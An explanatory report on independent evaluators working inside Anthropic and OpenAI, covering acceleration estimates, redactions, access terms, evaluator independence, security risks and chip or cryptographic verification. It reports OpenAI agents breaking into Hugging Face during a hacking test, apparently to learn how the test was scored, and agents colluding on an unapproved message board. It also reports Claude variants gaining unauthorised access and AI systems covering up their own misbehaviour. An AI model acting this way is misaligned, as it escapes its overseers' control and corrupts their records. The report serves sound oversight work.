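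Anthropic's public figures had already suggested that coding agents had a large effect on individual researchers' output. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024 to estimate that effect. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before and applied standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about quality is hard to check from outside, but an evaluator with access to the code could test it.

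METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

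AI helped mostly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change. The table lists the main figures separately.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, relative to the earlier rate |
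| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | Growth in scores with models from all developers included |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks |
| About 12 | Staff's estimate of their own productivity with AI |
| About 80% | METR's guess at AI's share of the acceleration |

None of these figures measures the danger from a model, which depends on what it can do, how it behaves and what safeguards surround it. The rate of progress affects how soon a more dangerous model might arrive. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

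METR also said its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow. The estimate could instead be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, or because AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR reported that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

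Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

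Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He thought the company had made the right decision, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

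The safety argument is reasonable, since a rival could use a description of a better training method. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions, and that interest was unusually strong at the time. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In 2025 Anthropic had asked METR to judge publicly whether its redactions were justified. This time, by Brinsa's account, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. An outside opinion on each group of redactions would help readers and need not reveal the redacted material.

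Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so this doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing. But METR could not insist on seeing the records, as a labour inspector can with records the law requires.

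METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Resident bank examiners face similar pressures.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

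### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had public and private versions. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also thought the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

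The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would have understood that the company was clearly below the threshold, when its own analysts thought they might have passed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

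METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

By November the threshold looked harder to defend. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes her. Thezvi found the acceleration unsurprising and thought that METR's team and others should have expected it.

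### How much did access change?

The models, dates and questions changed along with METR's access at Anthropic, so its work there is not a controlled test of whether an evaluator with more access finds more.

| METR's work | Models | Main question | Evidence beyond the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Could the models sabotage people's work and contribute to a catastrophe? | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews |
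| Review, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Could they cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Some non-public material and METR's own evaluations |
| Review, November 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Was the risk low, and had the company crossed its threshold? | Private version of the report and other internal data |
| Assessment, November 2026 | Released and unreleased models | How much was AI accelerating research? | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |

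Anthropic's research also seems to have sped up during this time, so later reviews would probably have found more acceleration with any level of access. The redactions may have been heavier in 2026 because of the subject, since the details of how a company trains better models are worth more to its competitors than most of what METR examined in 2025.

The two versions of the August report allow a fairer comparison because the company, date and question were the same. Readers of the public version learned that the acceleration was below two, while METR learned from the private version that it was about two and that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated growth in scores from 1.7 to 1.9. Neither difference is large, but both made the public account look too reassuring.

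Access changed METR's conclusions about risk much less. METR agreed in October 2025, in May 2026 and in its November review that the risk from the models in question was low. It might have reached the same view from outside, but it needed inside access to find that the company's public wording was more confident than its private analysis.

### METR's investigations at OpenAI

METR also investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI and METR published separate accounts on 26 August, with METR's covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

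METR also concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Without METR's judgement, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why its own systems misbehaved.

In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The findings cover the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

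## How much access do AI companies grant, and who controls what is published?

METR could examine Anthropic and OpenAI only on terms the companies had accepted, and those terms covered what METR saw and what it could publish. In autumn 2026 each company announced a broader programme for outside evaluators working inside the company, and both gave enough detail to compare the terms.

Both programmes are more formal than METR's first arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits, but made no formal commitments about access.

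### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced a scheme with three levels of access for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those at the top level also get access close to an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those at the middle level.

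SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. For now, Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish, so a lack of public criticism from SecureBio is weak evidence that it found nothing wrong.

METR is the only evaluator at the top level of access. Its six staff work on company computers and can use internal tools. Infobae reported that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how the company designs its models) are off limits.

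According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds architecture details because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team also can't show its work to other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but probably makes it harder for the team to have colleagues check its conclusions.

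METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

On paper, this is a clear improvement on METR's study of research acceleration, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive. If one of the redaction categories covers these details, METR may again be unable to publish much of its best evidence.

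These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, which may have strengthened METR's position. A less well-known evaluator might have got less favorable terms.

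### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals. The commentator thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months |
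| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | This run only, with a separate review of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

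Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards the successful ones. METR will be able to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so it may be able to tell when an unwanted behaviour first appeared, which nobody can learn from the finished model alone. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may also receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documentation, depending on the task.

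Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are more specific than the ones Cotra complained about. One clear attempt in OpenAI's internal records would disprove the third claim. If Apollo finds none, the value of that result depends on which records OpenAI let it see.

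OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, a suit OpenAI contests, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's own announcement.

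METR will set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than in METR's October proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. METR wrote in that proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is one of the questions auditors are best equipped to answer today. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The assessors may find relevant evidence, but investigating the allegation is not part of their task.

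Time also limits what evaluators can learn from this material. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI at first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's four months should allow its staff to read more of the evidence themselves.

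### The terms side by side

OpenAI has different terms for each assessor. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff, or others once OpenAI knows about it |
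| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
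| What employees say | No special rule announced | Publishable only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This protection is important, but many unfavourable findings rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could often remove the evidence and leave the conclusion unsupported. Apollo's announcement says OpenAI "may request" redactions, so it is unclear whether Apollo could refuse.

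Apollo can tell readers that redactions exist, but METR and Redwood could not independently do so when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

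METR published its own proposal for such arrangements on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms seem to meet most of these requests, at least for METR. Apollo's terms provide for openness about redactions and limits, but staff who are not on OpenAI's approved list can't speak to Apollo privately.

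### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

As an invented example, suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish this as its own finding, which is stronger evidence than the engineer's word. In that case the public loses nothing under the rule, provided OpenAI gives Apollo the logs.

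If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI. Apollo learned of the gap through direct access, but when OpenAI confirms it, the public gets a company statement that nobody outside has checked, much like the answers OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The conversation was still useful, because Apollo might not otherwise have known what to ask. OpenAI would also take a risk by answering falsely, since the engineer would know.

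If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. Readers learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal weakens the report, but not that the monitor may have been off. Apollo's announcement doesn't specify how much detail the report may give about what OpenAI refused to confirm. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to attest to whether its monitoring ran without interruption" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

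How much readers can infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless facts. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20% of the statements Apollo submits are damaging, and that OpenAI declines to attest to 90% of those. If it declines only 10% of the harmless ones, the chance that a refused statement is damaging is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%.

If OpenAI also declines 80% of the harmless statements for confidentiality reasons, the chance falls to about 22%, barely higher than before it refused. A company that refuses often can therefore hide damaging refusals among routine ones. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received, if its agreement allows that.

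The rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a report that printed every remark would sometimes accuse the company unfairly. Social auditing firms defend their reliance on documents in a similar way, and it has a similar drawback, since problems that leave no records tend to be left out of the report. An evaluator could deal with unreliable remarks by stating how many people made them and whether they had direct knowledge, without giving the company the final decision.

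The rule may also expose the person who spoke. If only four engineers knew about the monitor, OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that one of them probably talked. A labour inspector is not allowed to even tell an employer that there has been a complaint.

Employees who aren't on the approved list are more directly exposed. If one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a serious complaint about a manager would therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

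### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November programme falls far short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators with Slack access could see doubts that never reached a formal document and check whether what managers told them matched what the managers had told one another.

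OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims.

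There are no established standards, and Anthropic wrote much the same in September. That explains why OpenAI had to work out the details itself, but not why it settled on less than Altman had promised. Few employees need permission to talk to a colleague, and few work under an agreement that ends after six weeks. Ahmad is probably right that the access is deep in places. But an assessor can have source code and unreleased models that paying customers never see, and still be unable to follow an unexpected lead outside the agreed task.

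Some critics still see value in the programme. Nathan Calvin, who thinks METR's task is extremely narrow, called the projects reasonable collaborations and a good first step if OpenAI expands them. Thezvi praised the choice of evaluators and the questions, but concluded that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

### Three dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

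All three have since criticised the November programme, arguing that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden and that the company is retreating from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

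The stated reason isn't enough to tell whether the dismissals were fair. Many companies would also have dismissed the researchers for giving outsiders secrets unrelated to the investigation, but if they shared evidence that the investigators needed, OpenAI punished them for helping its own evaluators. The researchers may judge OpenAI harshly because they lost their jobs, but outsiders can check their main criticism of the programme against the terms Apollo has published.

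Whatever the reason, other employees now know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs over what they shared. Thezvi expects this to discourage people from speaking. Apollo would have difficulty measuring the effect because it can't count conversations that don't happen.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI has a legitimate security reason to know who will handle its source code, but it could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic.

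Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture described its investment more broadly as one in AI safety, so some of its money may not go towards evaluating Anthropic.

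Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Gujarat audit experiment used such a pool, but the researchers also assigned auditors at random. If AI companies paid into a pool but still picked their evaluators, the evaluators would have the same reason to please them.

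Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how its clients use AI. It is also a conflict of interest, since Accenture benefits when clients trust AI products enough to pay for help with them, and a damaging report on Anthropic's models could cost it business. But a company with annual revenue of about $70 billion can afford to lose Anthropic's fees more easily than a small testing firm could.

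On the day the partnership was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment to the evaluator should depend on its findings.

The letter doesn't rule out a fixed fee from the company. But if the company can decline to renew the contract after an unfavourable report, any fee depends partly on the findings, so the letter's third condition has little effect without protection against this. The ban on other significant business may be the hardest condition for Accenture to meet, depending on how much of its client work involves Anthropic.

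METR depends less on the companies for money. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address the criticism about investors and personal ties.

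Goodfire's independence is doubtful for another reason. According to The Information, as cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, though criticizing a possible buyer would still be awkward. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work for OpenAI. That would matter less if the public treated Goodfire's findings as engineering help rather than an outside judgement of OpenAI's safety.

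### What Google, Meta and xAI offer

Google and Meta have taken part in a more limited exercise, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's thread as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

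METR openly described the concessions it made to companies. It offered them a "silent exit", which presumably meant they could withdraw without METR announcing it. It set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

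The option to withdraw silently is the most troubling of these concessions. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its results. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the report makes the industry look safer than it is. But without this option, some companies might not have taken part, and METR would have learned nothing about their internal models.

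METR lists xAI among the companies that give it access to models for its evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House accord on independent evaluation. None of the three is publicly known to have evaluators working inside the company on terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Could an evaluator check without warning?

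Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said publicly that outside evaluators have a right to make unannounced checks. At Anthropic, METR may not need that right for the records it can already reach, because its staff can open an incident log on any day, as resident bank examiners can. Managers could still move a sensitive discussion to a channel that METR can't see, though the company has encouraged the employees around them to share information.

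OpenAI's programme is closer to an announced audit, because the company knows beforehand what each assessor will examine, which staff they can talk to and roughly when they will leave. Within those limits, METR can choose which parts of the training run to search, so OpenAI can't be sure which records METR will read.

Stored records can also provide some of the benefit of a surprise visit. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood when they began, so improvements OpenAI made during the test could not make the result look better. An AI company usually keeps earlier versions of its code, whereas a factory inspector can't go back to check whether a fire exit was locked last month.

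Evaluators can rely on logs only if nobody has altered them, so they need to check which people and AI systems can edit the logs. In October, METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what AI agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems.

Some safeguards depend on people as well as software, and an evaluator would learn more about those from a surprise test. With the company's general consent, she could have an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action on a date the monitoring staff don't know, and see whether anyone responds.

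## What are the risks of giving outsiders access, and can technology reduce them?

AI companies cite security and confidentiality as reasons to limit what evaluators can see and publish. Some of these reasons are strong, because certain leaks would harm the public as well as the company.

### The case against wide access

The worst leak would be of a model's weights. Anyone who copies them can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites this as an example of accidental exposure.

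Each additional organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak. If each of n evaluators independently has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten evaluators and a 2% risk for each (invented figures), the chance is about 18%.

Training methods are easier to steal than weights because an evaluator can memorize them. A less careful rival that learned them could build a dangerous model sooner. Evaluators may also produce hazardous information. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may leave transcripts with usable instructions, and a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards is useful to attackers until the company fixes the problem. Records of how people use a model contain private conversations that customers never agreed to let an evaluator read.

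Some evaluators work with several competitors. METR, for example, has had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even a scrupulous evaluator can't forget what she learned at one company when she questions staff at the next, and a hacker who broke into her organisation might obtain secrets from all four.

Tests can also harm people who aren't involved in them. Evaluators often measure hacking abilities on versions of a model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which such versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given them internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits. Companies'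 own tests carry the same risk, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but adding outside testers creates more test environments that could be misconfigured.

### Security or publicity?

A company can use any of these risks as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Asking what a reader could do with the information helps distinguish a real risk from an excuse. For example, instructions for getting past a filter help an attacker until the company repairs it, but revealing after the repair that the filter had failed for two weeks mostly makes the company look careless.

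It also matters whether the company objects to an evaluator seeing something or only to her publishing it. Fear of theft is a good reason to control where she reads a document, but not to remove an unfavourable conclusion from her report. Some redactions serve both security and the company's own interests, as in METR's November report.

Evaluators may protect a company's reputation without being ordered to. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for the customers involved to comment publicly before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes.

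### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues studied which kinds of access create which risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project, but the report does not necessarily reflect its views.

The resulting matrix has a row for each type of access and a column for each risk. Hurel and colleagues rate a combination high if the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. They rate it medium if the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

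| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
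| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone can train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. Yet evaluators have reason to want it, since fine-tuning best recovered hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment. Stolen login details and accounts left open after a project ends make all the other risks worse.

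The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of their examples don't involve third-party evaluation, so the matrix doesn't show how often evaluators leak information. It also has no row for interviewing staff or reading internal messages, which is much of what METR does at Anthropic.

Hurel and colleagues recommend matching the protections to the type of access instead of restricting all access. Evaluators would undergo a security assessment, then get only the access their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically. The developer would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms. The paper also recommends that developers and evaluators agree on common definitions of access levels, develop shared security standards and update the matrix with data from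 real incidents.

### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In one, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, which gives access to a developer's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

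METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given it free credits, so it received no bill that could have alerted it.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it.

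METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. This is its own account, though an outside security firm, Calif, checked its findings about the March theft. METR also showed the post to several AI companies and made minor wording changes based on their feedback. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending.

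Separating sensitive from ordinary work limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to companies' secrets. It helped less in May, when sensitive data was in the wrong database. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification for its security, but a certificate can't show whether a researcher has put a key on a personal server.

### Working where the data can't leave

The simplest protection is to keep the work on the company's premises and machines, as METR does at Anthropic. The evaluator then has no copy to lose, and the company can record what she opens. But the company also learns from these records what she is looking for.

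Companies can vet evaluators' staff before they start. Vetting may keep out a spy, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes like the one in March.

An evaluator that works for several companies can also separate its teams. METR sorts data into four levels of sensitivity, from published results up to details of training methods, release dates and internal incidents. It keeps the top two levels behind information barriers.

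A secure remote environment lets an evaluator study a model's weights without receiving them. The company loads the model onto machines that can't send data out. The evaluator uploads her own code, which runs beside the model and can read its activations or fine-tune a copy. Software or a person then checks that the results contain only what both sides agreed to release, such as test scores. Afterwards the company deletes the copy and the evaluator's account expires. Hurel and colleagues recommend such "no-export environments" to protect the model from theft.

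Limiting how much data can leave protects weights much better than ideas. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. At a limit of five megabytes a day, copying out the whole model would take 40,000 days, or about 110 years. A description of a training method could fit in one short paragraph, well within a single day's limit.

The evaluator also has to trust the company to load the right model, and not to study her test code and train the model to pass. Proofs from hardware or cryptography could help her verify that the company loaded the right model.

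### Proof from a chip

Some modern processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't easily read or alter. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key. An outsider who knows the approved software's fingerprint can check that the signature is valid and that the fingerprints match. Engineers call this remote attestation. The statement comes from a chip, whereas OpenAI's answers to METR came from the company.

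*AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on AI chips. The same kind of hardware can protect secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools to better secure the company's model weights and its users' data.

An outsider who relies on a chip's proof has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the proof depends on the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Relying on the proof also ties the check to particular chips.

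### Proof from mathematics

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a manufacturer. They rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large n × n tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only about n² steps. If C is wrong, a random r drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error. More elaborate random checks can cover a language model's whole calculation, and further techniques can hide the secret numbers in it.

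Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves that a specific model generated a specific output, which is known as provable inference. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later change to fit different ones, and then generates a proof for each reply. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check that they match without seeing the weights.

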